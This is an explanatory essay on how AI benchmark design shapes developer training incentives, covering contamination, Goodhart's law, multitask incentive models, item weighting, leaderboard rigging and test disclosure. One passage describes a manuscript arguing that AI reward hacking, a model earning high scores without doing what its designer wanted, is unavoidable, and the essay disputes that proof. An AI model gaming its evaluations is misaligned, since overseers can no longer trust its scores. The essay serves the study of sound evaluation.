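# Designing AI capability benchmarks that developers can train against

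## What it means to train against a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a standard set of problems for testing and comparing models. The evaluator is the person or organisation that designs the problems, runs the models on them and publishes the scores. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and wants it to score well. Customers, investors and journalists read the scores, so developers train their next models partly to score well. A benchmark therefore influences which skills AI systems acquire, as well as measuring the ones they already have. Whether that influence does any good depends largely on how the evaluator builds the test.

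### From answers to rewards

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that OpenAI released in August 2024, has all the usual parts. It contains 500 items, an item being a single problem. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from a research institute that runs the test itself, each item comes from a real issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The model receives the project's code and the text of the issue, and edits the code. A grader then decides whether the edit earns credit. In this case the grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. The score is a plain average:

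s = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ) / m

where m is the number of items and yᵢ is 1 if the model solved item i and 0 if it did not. A model that resolves 320 of the 500 issues scores 64%. Most benchmarks average in this way, and as Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out, the plain average treats every item as equally valuable, whether or not anybody meant it to.

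A leaderboard then ranks the models. One of the leaderboards on the SWE-bench site runs every model in the same bare command-line setup, so that differences in the surrounding software do not blur the comparison. What a developer gains from its place on such a table can go into a short formula, which Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use as the starting point for a game between developers:

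U = R(rank) − c(e)

Here R(rank) is the reward for a given rank, which never falls as rank improves, and c(e) is the cost of the effort e that the developer puts into this benchmark. The reward depends only on rank, so a half-point gain adds nothing if it overtakes nobody but may add a great deal if it overtakes the leader.

The rewards for a high benchmark score come from people other than the evaluator. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) observes that developers promote new models with coding scores and companies use those scores to choose their tools. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the scores also influence funders, who move capital towards high scorers, and regulators, who cannot see a model's abilities directly and have to rely on public signals. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the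 Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that chief executives cite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a top score on a single puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI.

### When the evaluator also fixed the training data

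Older machine-learning benchmarks were more tightly controlled. The evaluator split a dataset in two, gave everyone the first part to train on and ranked the resulting models on the second. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the field's advances in the 2010s, worked this way. Since every contestant trained on the same pictures, a higher rank was decent evidence of a better learning method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how such tests began as a tool for funding decisions and became machine learning's "iron rule", under which researchers justify a new algorithm by beating the best existing score.

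Accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of the models, surprisingly, mostly did. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could, and retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

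Language-model benchmarks typically supply only the test. The developer chooses the training data, usually a vast web crawl plus much else, and the evaluator neither controls it nor knows what is in it. A lower-ranked model may be the better one, because the model above it "may have simply crammed better for the test", in the essay's phrase. Developers now compete partly on preparation, which used to be the same for every model in the comparison.

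### Three ways to raise a coding score

A benchmark's construct is the skill an evaluator wants to measure, as distinct from the score. For SWE-bench Verified, the construct is something like the ability to repair real software. A developer can try to raise the score in three ways.

The slowest way to raise the score is to make the model a better programmer in general, by training it on many languages, long projects, code review and vague requests from users. This raises the score on the 500 items and would also raise the score on a programming test that nobody has written yet. But much of the money goes toward abilities that this leaderboard doesn't measure.

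A developer can also train on the test task, meaning the kind of problem from which the benchmark's items are drawn. For SWE-bench Verified, this means practising on problems that each consist of a Python project, a written issue and a set of unit tests, without using the benchmark's own 500. *SWE-smith* (2025) offers 50,000 such practice problems from 128 GitHub projects, and a model trained on them reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on similar data raised one open model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. The paper interprets this 42-point gain as improved software engineering. Much of it probably is, since a model can learn to fix bugs by practising on thousands of real ones. But some of it may be familiarity with short, well-specified Python issues, and that part would be score inflation, a gain in score without a matching gain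 in the construct. The benchmark score alone doesn't show how large each part is.

Milder forms of the same practice are common. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which named the practice, counts among them rewriting training text as questions and answers, and choosing training data by testing which mixture does best on benchmarks.

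Finally, a developer can train on the test set, meaning the 500 items or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can happen without bad intent because the issues and their human fixes are public on GitHub, where any web crawler can collect them. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI gave leakage into training data as one reason for dropping its own benchmark.

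Only training on the test set is plainly against the rules. A score on 500 items is useful because it estimates how the model would do on other items of the same kind, and that estimate fails if the model has seen the answers. The estimate still holds if the model has only practiced the task. A model that has trained on 50,000 similar programming issues and scores 64% will resolve about 64% of new issues like those in the test. Such training does make the score a doubtful guide to programming in general, but no rule of testing forbids that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task "not a malpractice" and start from the premise that it is acceptable or at least unavoidable. Developers have always wanted to close the gap between predicting the next word and doing useful work, and knowledge of that work helps. Chen and colleagues also note that training on the task is hard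 to detect and that benchmark rules often do not exclude it.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Schaeffer et al., 2026) classes selecting training examples that closely resemble the test as a form of gaming, with effects similar to memorisation. This is fair when a practice problem is a test item with the variable names changed, but resemblance comes in degrees, and there is no agreed point at which it becomes gaming. Developers also train on the task to different extents, which affects comparisons between models. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these differences accounted for much of the apparent lead of newer models over older ones.

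### Goodhart's law and its milder cases

Social scientists met this problem long before AI developers did. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, Keith Hoskin later rephrased it, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. According to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor. Applied to benchmarks, Goodhart's law implies that training against a benchmark can make its scores less reliable, and Campbell's law implies that it can also distort the training itself.

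Read literally, Goodhart's law would make it hopeless to design a test for developers to train against. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the literal reading is too strong. They write the metric M as the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

For a benchmark, M is the score, G is the construct, and ξ is everything else that moves the score. Optimisation is represented by keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. The two quantities that matter are the correlation between G and M and the average of G, both among the remaining cases.

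| Effect | Correlation of score and goal as the threshold rises | Average goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | approaches its minimum |

The benign case arises when goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. For large m,

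E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is 0.8, so raising the threshold by one point raises the goal by about 0.8 points. Meanwhile, the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/m, because the cases that clear a very high threshold all score just above it, and the small differences between their scores are mostly noise.

The strong case requires a discrepancy with a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large discrepancies also tend to occur where the goal is small. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme discrepancy, and the average value of the goal falls towards zero as the score threshold rises. A thinner tail makes it fall faster in this example, so the result depends on how the discrepancy and the goal vary together as well as on the thickness of the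 tail.

A benchmark differs from this model because scores stop at 100% and a developer can spend money on ξ directly, as well as pick high scorers from a fixed population. The paper leaves adversarial players for later work. The qualitative lesson still seems to hold. Pressure on a proxy does the most harm where something other than the goal can push the score very far, and an evaluator has some control over that.

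### Measuring and steering

In the benign case, everyone improves but the ranking loses its meaning. This can happen because a benchmark both measures models, which helps a buyer choose between two of them today, and influences what developers work on, which affects what next year's models can do. Dave and colleagues write that lasting benchmarks "do more than measure" because each defines what counts as progress and guides later research. Haupt and colleagues find that research has mostly studied the two roles separately, with one body of work on benchmarks as measuring instruments and another on benchmarks as incentive systems.

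A benchmark can measure a skill well but direct training badly. For example, 500 small Python repairs with a flawless grader give a precise estimate of skill at small Python repairs. If users mainly need help with long projects in other languages, each dollar that a developer shifts towards raising the score is taken away from meeting those users' needs. Keeping the individual items secret does not solve this. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that a developer who knows which tasks a benchmark covers has reason to narrow its training to them even when no item leaks.

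Conversely, training against a benchmark can improve models while making their ranking less reliable. Suppose the evaluator publishes the test along with practice problems so varied that a model must become good at programming to master them. Every developer trains on them, and every model gets better. But the ranking now depends partly on how long each model trained on the problems, so a buyer who takes it for a ranking of underlying ability may pick the wrong model.

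### Making the skill the cheapest route

If developers will train against a benchmark, the easiest way to raise the score should be to acquire the capability it is meant to measure. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, similarly argues that a benchmark measures "the simplest way to improve scores on it", regardless of its name. The post suggests imagining a model trained on many problems like those in the benchmark until it scores 90%, then asking what it still could not do. For SWE-bench Verified, the model might still be unable to work out what to build without a clearly written issue, or to work in a language other than Python.

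Two costs enter here. The learning cost is what a developer spends to give a model one more skill. The nearest thing to a measured version comes from Haupt and colleagues, who divide the price of one more unit of a training activity by the gain in score that the unit brings:

cost per unit of score = price of activity k / (∂y / ∂aₖ)

where y is the score on an item and aₖ the amount of activity k. They put one example for supervised fine-tuning (training on questions paired with good answers) at about $0.0002. If a thousand varied examples raise a model's chance of solving an item by one percentage point, the point costs 20 cents. If ten copies of the item's own answer do the same, it costs a fifth of a cent. The numbers of examples are invented, but they show the difficulty: the formula prices a point of score, and a shortcut can be the cheapest way to buy one. The evaluator wants the lowest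 price, over all the routes open to the developer, to belong to a route that builds the skill.

An agent, a system that can run commands and change files, has many routes to a higher score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states the rule for designers: "every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task." Epoch AI limits these routes when it runs SWE-bench Verified. It cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue, because that part contains the human solution.

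The monitoring cost is what an evaluator spends to test one more skill or item reliably. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers checked the candidate items, with three assigned to each. Expenses like that push evaluators towards problems that are easy to collect and quick to mark by machine. According to shash42, this is a common reason why a benchmark covers only a small part of the ability it is named after. It takes less work to prepare a model for such a narrow test than to teach it the whole skill.

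The evaluator cannot set the rewards for rank, see a model's underlying quality or limit a developer's effort, so it can act only through the test itself. It can change how much each item counts. It can choose what to disclose. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, now bases 60% of its main index on private test sets or hidden answers. The evaluator can also limit how often developers see their scores and in how much detail, and replace items before developers learn them too well. It can equalise preparation by training every model on the same task data before scoring, a protocol called tune-before-test. It can change the grading. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in the same index, a project's maintainers say whether they would accept the model's code, so grading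 does not rely on unit tests alone. Finally, the evaluator can audit the results with a second test of the same construct for which developers did not prepare, or with the published leakage checks that Ganhotra wants beside every coding leaderboard.

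## How scoring some skills draws effort from others

Economists have long studied jobs that an employer can only partly measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a debate over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, because standardised exams test only narrow basic skills, and so preferred a fixed salary with no bonus. Their preference makes sense if a bonus moves effort from one part of the job to another as well as adding to it.

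In the model, a principal (the school) wants several kinds of work from an agent (the teacher). The agent chooses how much effort to put into each kind and bears the cost. The principal cannot see the effort. It sees only noisy measurements of some of the results, and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them. With benchmarks, the developer is the agent and the evaluator acts as the principal, although the developer's money comes from customers and investors.

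Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is about honest teachers who respond to what the school pays for, so the argument doesn't depend on cheating. They do mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes the answers to a state test in 1989, which is the school equivalent of training on the test set.

### Paying for one skill out of two

Take a developer that can build two skills. The benchmark tests how well a model repairs short Python issues, and a₁ is the effort that goes into this. No benchmark tests how well the model works out what a vague request calls for, and a₂ is the effort that goes into that. Together they cost

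cost = ½(a₁² + a₂² + 2c·a₁·a₂)

The number c describes how work on one skill affects work on the other. If c is positive, work on one skill makes the other harder to improve, perhaps because both need the same engineers and computers. If c is negative, it makes the other easier to improve.

The score pays v for each unit of a₁. The developer also values each unit of a₂ at 1 for reasons of its own, such as keeping its existing customers. It therefore maximises v·a₁ + a₂ − cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives v = a₁ + c·a₂ and 1 = a₂ + c·a₁, and solving this pair gives

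a₁ = (v − c) / (1 − c²)

a₂ = (1 − c·v) / (1 − c²)

| Reward v for the tested skill | Tested a₁, c = 0.5 | Untested a₂, c = 0.5 | Tested a₁, c = −0.5 | Untested a₂, c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the skills compete, doubling the reward triples work on the tested skill and eliminates work on the other. If users value each skill at 1, the benefit to users minus the developer's cost falls from 0.67 to 0.5 to 0 as the reward rises, even though leaderboard scores keep improving. When the skills support each other, the same increase in reward raises work on the untested skill from 2 to 2.67. If c is zero, work on the untested skill stays at 1 regardless of the reward.

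Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how large the reward should be when the principal can measure only one of the two skills:

v = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each skill is worth to the principal. σ² is the noise in measuring the first skill, and r is the agent's dislike of risk. The C terms describe how the agent's costs rise with effort. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is c, so without noise the formula simplifies to v = B₁ − c·B₂.

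It holds as long as the agent puts some work into both skills. If the skills are equally valuable and c is 0.5, the principal should pay half of what the tested skill is worth. If c is still 0.5 but the untested skill is worth twice as much as the tested one, the right reward is zero, however accurate the test, which leaves the fixed salary that the opponents of bonuses wanted. If c is −0.5 and the skills are equally valuable, the principal should pay 1.5 times what the tested skill is worth, because rewarding it also increases effort on the other one.

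Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. An evaluator cannot set the reward directly, but can add items that test vague requests or give the Python repairs less weight in the total.

Commercial clients often offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, but homeowners rarely do, even though delays cause them real trouble. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that commercial clients can specify and check quality, so a builder can't earn the bonus by rushing. By the same logic, a benchmark can safely reward one skill strongly if somebody also checks the skills that compete with it for developers' effort. This is a reason to check a skill that is hard to measure, even when its scores are not very informative in themselves.

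Splitting the job can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer can similarly train a specialised coding model alongside its general one. The two models would still compete for the same engineers and chips, so this probably solves only part of the problem.

### A precise score for the wrong work

Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that contracts that pay an agent for something other than what the principal wants generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the principal's objective, so removing the noise from a score does not solve the problem.

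Suppose that users value correct code and readable code equally, and that work on one makes the other neither easier nor harder. If the score rises only with correctness, then even with the best possible reward, the net benefit is half of what it could be with a score that tracked both qualities. If the score also rises with the length of the answer, at the same rate as with correctness, the developer puts half its effort into padding that has no value to users, and the best attainable net benefit falls from half to a quarter of that amount.

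These fractions depend on the angle between two arrows, one for the mix of qualities that users want and one for the mix that the score rewards. With costs like those above and c = 0, the attainable share of the benefit is the squared cosine of that angle. The evaluator can narrow the angle only by changing what the score counts, not by adding more items of the same kind.

### Whether skills compete

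So the harm from a narrow benchmark depends heavily on c, which recent papers on benchmark incentives mostly assume rather than measure. There are plausible arguments for either sign. Skills compete for limited computing time, staff and model capacity. But general improvements to a model tend to help with many skills at once. For example, a model that has learned to read a large codebase carefully has probably learned something useful for code review too. The sign may also depend on the training method. Broad training on a lot of varied text seems more likely than a final round of drilling on one kind of question to make skills support each other.

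There is some evidence that training on leaked benchmark data, the narrowest kind of preparation, can make a model worse at other tasks (Zhou and colleagues, 2023, cited in Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*). This doesn't show that honest practice on a wide range of programming problems would have the same effect.

Wang and Huang (2026) go much further in an unreviewed manuscript, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They treat the AI model as the agent and its designer as the principal, but the mathematics would fit a developer and an evaluator equally well. The evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all of them, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by what the designer really wants. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never gives an uncovered dimension more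 effort than the designer would want, and usually gives it less. They conclude that reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its designer wanted, is a structural feature of any optimised system and not a bug that engineers can fix.

The proof assumes most of what is in dispute. It assumes that total effort is fixed and that each dimension improves only through effort spent on that dimension, which rules out the case where work on a tested skill also improves an untested one.

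The manuscript's more interesting argument is that every tool an agent has adds something to check, and so does every pair of tools that work together. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools create at least 210. An evaluator whose budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of those dimensions. How quickly this matters in practice depends on how many pairs interact, which the manuscript leaves as an unknown constant.

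### Choosing the weight of each item

If a benchmark directs effort, taking a plain average of the scores is a decision about where effort should go. Haupt and colleagues adapt the 1991 model to ask what the weights should be. They use the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the developer's effort on each training activity |
| A | how much each activity raises the expected score on each item |
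| C | the cost of effort, including how activities raise or lower each other's cost |
| Σ | the noise in the item scores, and how far the noise in different items moves together |
| r | the developer's dislike of risk |
| w | the value to society of a better result on each item |
| v | the weight of each item in the published score |
| M | how much the weight on one item raises the expected score on each item |

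The item scores are y = Aa + ε, where ε is random noise with covariance Σ. The evaluator publishes the weighted total vᵀy (the superscript T means that a vector or matrix is transposed, so this is just the sum of each weight times its item's score). The developer sees the weights and chooses its effort to maximise the expected total, minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk:

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½r·vᵀΣv

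Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, so the developer chooses a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected item scores are then AC⁻¹Aᵀv. Haupt and colleagues write M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ, which makes the expected scores Mv and the cost of the effort ½vᵀMv. Society values the scores at wᵀMv. After subtracting the cost and the risk, the evaluator wants to maximise

W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r·vᵀΣv

The derivative is zero when Mw = (M + rΣ)v, which gives the best weights:

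v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

The formula is easier to read when M and Σ vary along the same underlying directions, which the paper calls concepts. Each concept j then has its own improvability λⱼ and its own noise σⱼ, and its weight is

vⱼ = wⱼ / (1 + r·σⱼ/λⱼ)

If two concepts are equally valuable to society, with w, λ and r all equal to 1, the one with a noise of 0.25 gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the one with a noise of 4 gets a weight of 1/5, or 0.2. A plain average would weight them equally. If the first concept were four times harder to improve, with λ at 0.25, its weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

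Noise matters in this model only because developers dislike it. A training run may fail to raise a noisy score even if the model improved, so a cautious developer demands a bigger reward before it invests. If r is zero and M can be inverted, everything except w cancels out, and each item should be weighted by its value.

If each activity improves exactly one item, A drops out of the formula and the best weights become (I + rCΣ)⁻¹w, where I is the identity matrix. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's general solution in different notation. In their framework, an untested skill is one measured with infinite noise, so the formula again gives a tested skill less weight if it competes with the untested one and more if it supports the untested one. But Haupt and colleagues define society's interests only over the items in the benchmark. To use their formula to prevent neglect of untested skills, an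 evaluator would have to list those skills and estimate how each one interacts with the rest.

Competition between developers is a bigger complication, because the basic model has a single developer whose payoff rises with its score, whereas leaderboards reward rank. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues model two identical developers competing for a prize. The formula keeps its shape, but a new number, which can be negative, replaces r. In the usual case, it is negative when the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize is large relative to the noise, and noisy concepts then deserve more weight. This is probably because a big prize already leads developers to spend more than the improvements are worth, and a noisier contest weakens the incentive to overspend. First place on a famous leaderboard may well be a prize of this size, so the 0.8 and 0.2 above illustrate the formula and are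 not advice.

### An audit of older benchmark items

Haupt and colleagues also tried to estimate the ingredients for real items. They used OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU, school science questions (ARC-Challenge), mathematics word problems (MathQA), and two sets in which the model picks the most plausible continuation or solution for an everyday situation (HellaSwag and PIQA).

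To measure improvability, Haupt and colleagues used EvoLM, a family of models that differ in how much of each kind of training they received. The versions in the audit have 4 billion parameters. Some received more pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Others received more supervised fine-tuning, or more reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. For each item, Haupt and colleagues fitted a straight line to the probability of a correct answer as one kind of training increased, then converted the slope into dollars.

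| Cheapest way to improve the item | Share of items | Median cost per full unit of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

A full unit means going from 0% to 100%, so a gain of ten percentage points costs about a tenth of each figure. Items that respond best to pretraining cost 29 times as much to improve as those that respond best to fine-tuning. If all items had equal weight, a developer would spend only on the fine-tuning items.

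The paper suggests that benchmarks designed with incentives in mind would reduce this distortion. Its formula doesn't obviously do so, because it gives more weight to items that take less effort to improve, other things being equal. Items that take more effort would get more weight only if society valued them more or their scores were less noisy.

The dollar figures depend on the assumed price of a fine-tuning example, roughly what it costs to have a large model write a mathematics problem with its solution. Examples written by human experts would cost far more, which might change the cheapest route for many items.

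The same data offer a hint about whether skills compete. All of EvoLM's fine-tuning examples were mathematics problems, yet fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve a HellaSwag item about tricks with trained dogs and an MMLU item about public relations. Taken at face value, this means that practice in mathematics improved unrelated skills, but the models may just have become more used to answering questions. The estimates for some items are also very uncertain. The dog item ranks 1,489th by cost out of nearly 15,000, but its 95% interval runs from 194th to 13,373rd. Haupt and colleagues also dropped items whose scores fell with more training, which are the items that would show skills competing.

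The estimates of what each item is worth draw on a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted a human to stay involved. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched benchmark items to 24 kinds of mental work, such as analysing data or scheduling. Few items matched work where people welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. When the model assessed the items as if the AI worked alone, only 6% of the weighted matches were to such work.

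For each of the 52 mathematics items in the comparison, at least one general-knowledge item scored better on workers' preferences, counting both replacement and assistance. The result held when two people repeated the matching by hand on 28 items. But the scores are sensitive to the choice of judge. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.2 gave rankings that correlated with the originals at only 0.67 for replacement and 0.50 for assistance.

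The survey does not justify dropping mathematics from benchmarks, because it reflects what workers want from AI in their own jobs. It leaves out students, employers, consumers and scientists who need proofs checked, as well as any benefit that mathematical training has for other skills. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge most of these omissions and present the workers' view as one possible standard. An evaluator with another standard would get different weights from the same formula.

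The noise estimates come from PolyPythias, a set of much smaller models with 410 million parameters. Its makers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the data. Haupt and colleagues compared eight seeds at ten stages of training. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were the noisiest benchmarks. HellaSwag had about three times the noise of MMLU even after a correction for difficulty, probably because its designers chose wrong answers that would fool weak models. The model then rates the right answer and the best wrong one almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model flips the choice.

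Low noise can be misleading here. The small models got a typical MMLU item right only 16% of the time, worse than guessing among four options, and they gave nearly the same answers whatever the seed. An item that a model reliably gets wrong has little noise, but that doesn't show how precisely the item would measure a better model. Measurements on models closer to the current frontier could reorder the whole list, but there is no public set of large models trained with many seeds to test this.

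Haupt and colleagues do not combine the three estimates into a set of weights, because that would require a value for r and a decision about whose welfare counts. *Optimal Aggregation Mechanisms for AI Benchmarking and Platinum Benchmarks* uses a very similar model but proposes a more practical method. Experts and language models would certify "platinum items", which measure precisely, test something socially valuable and take developers fairly little effort to improve on. This avoids the matrix algebra, though the certifiers would still have to agree on what is valuable.

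### How many datasets it takes to reach the top

Many benchmarks combine dozens of datasets, and the rule for combining them affects how narrowly a developer can prepare. Gordienko and colleagues measured this effect for the crudest kind of preparation, which is training on the test data itself. They treat the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot. They then count how many voters the developer has to bribe.

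Under the ordinary mean, the answer is a simple sum. Let m be the number of datasets, Δ the gap between the model's average and the leader's, and G₍₁₎, G₍₂₎ and so on the largest possible gains on single datasets, in descending order. The developer needs the smallest k for which

G₍₁₎ + G₍₂₎ + … + G₍ₖ₎ ≥ m·Δ

A model that trails by an average of 3 points across 57 datasets needs 171 more points in total to catch up. Gaining 40 points on each of its five weakest datasets would be enough.

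Mean win rate instead averages, across datasets, the share of models that a model equals or beats. Once a model comes first on a dataset, further points there don't raise its mean win rate, so the developer has to improve it on another. The developer also has to overtake every rival with the same selection of datasets. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets each model on two public leaderboards would need. The table gives the median across models.

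| Rule for combining datasets | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority: equal or beat each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection, because ordinary optimisation software finds the exact answer for 24 or 57 datasets, and the researchers used such software to produce their figures.

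The medians describe typical models, most of which are far from the top. A strong model needs a smaller gain to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of the models (roughly 44) could each reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer if ranked by the mean, compared with about 0.5% (roughly 22) if ranked by mean win rate. Mean win rate therefore makes rigging harder for developers of strong models too, but by much less than for developers of typical ones.

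The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that training on a dataset brings a perfect score there, that rivals don't improve, and that scores on all other datasets stay the same (c = 0). A developer needs more datasets than the table shows if training on one lowers scores on others, and fewer if it raises them.

The paper is about cheating, but much of its reasoning also applies to honest work. If models are ranked by mean score, a developer that spends a year making its model outstanding at three subjects gets full credit for every point gained. Under mean win rate, the credit stops once the model leads in those three subjects, and the easiest way to raise its score further is to improve at something else. An evaluator that wants broad skills therefore has a reason to prefer mean win rate.

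Mean win rate also has drawbacks. A model's score depends on which other models are on the list, so adding one model can reverse the order of two others. A small difference in score can also move a model past many others with similar scores. HELM, an evaluation suite, first used mean win rate because its tests had different scales, but switched to mean score for its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard because of these two drawbacks. An evaluator could publish both measures. If a model ranks first on mean score but much lower on win rate, its lead probably comes from a few datasets, which would matter to a buyer who needs it to do well on the others.

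## When to announce what will be tested

An evaluator can usually test only a small part of a subject, so it has to decide whether to tell developers which part. If students cannot predict what a test will cover, they have to study everything, and many educators would call such a test good for that reason. The economist Edward Lazear argued that unpredictable tests suit some learners and fail others, depending on how hard it is for them to learn and how hard it is for somebody else to test them. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) starts from the problem of placing police along a road.

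### Police on a road

A road has Z miles and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if an officer is watching it. If the officers hide at random, each mile is watched with probability G/Z, so the expected fine for speeding on it is KG/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if V is above KG/Z and nowhere if V is below it. If the police announce their positions and V is less than K, drivers slow down on the G watched miles and speed on all the others.

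Announcing therefore deters more speeding when

KG/Z < V < K

When there are few officers, hidden police deter nobody, so announcing their positions is better because it keeps G miles safe. When there are many, hidden police keep the whole road safe, and announcing their positions would make the unwatched miles unsafe.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to tax audits, where the aims of deterring cheating and raising money can conflict. Suppose the tax authority has too few auditors to deter cheating by random checks. If it announces which G items on the tax form it will check, taxpayers report those items honestly and pay V on each, or GV in total. If it doesn't announce them, taxpayers cheat on everything, and the authority collects GK in fines, which is more than GV. An evaluator can face a similar conflict, since a secret test may accurately show that a model lacks most skills without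 giving its developer enough reason to teach them.

### Three learning costs

For a test, the road becomes a body of n skills and the officers become m questions, each on a different skill. K is what the learner loses for each tested skill it has not learned. Lazear's example is a student whose wrong answers lower the chance of getting into a good college. V is the cost of learning one skill.

If the questions are secret, each skill has a probability m/n of appearing on the test. The student learns every skill if V < Km/n and none if V is higher. If the teacher announces the questions, the student learns m skills if V < K.

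With 100 skills, 10 questions and a loss of 5 for each failure, the expected loss from leaving a skill unlearned is 5 × 10/100, or 0.5, if the developer isn't told which skills will be tested.

| Learning cost V | Skills learned if the questions are secret | Skills learned if the teacher announces them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 6, preparing for a question isn't worthwhile even when the student knows it will come up. Only a larger K would make it worthwhile, whatever the disclosure policy.

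For the middle row, a third policy works better than either of these two. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) reviews research on how releasing information changes behaviour. It points out that when speeding is so tempting that hidden police don't deter it, partly predictable patrols work better than either full secrecy or full announcement. In the example, the teacher can declare 24 skills testable and draw the ten questions from those. The expected loss on each declared skill is then 5 × 10/24, or about 2.08, which is just above the learning cost, so the student learns all 24.

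Ten questions with a loss of 5 each create a total expected loss of 50, which the teacher can spread over any number of skills. Students learn a skill only if its share is at least 2, so the limit is Km/V, or 25 skills. If each skill needed only 0.3, the 50 would cover 166 skills, which is more than the subject contains, so secrecy would work.

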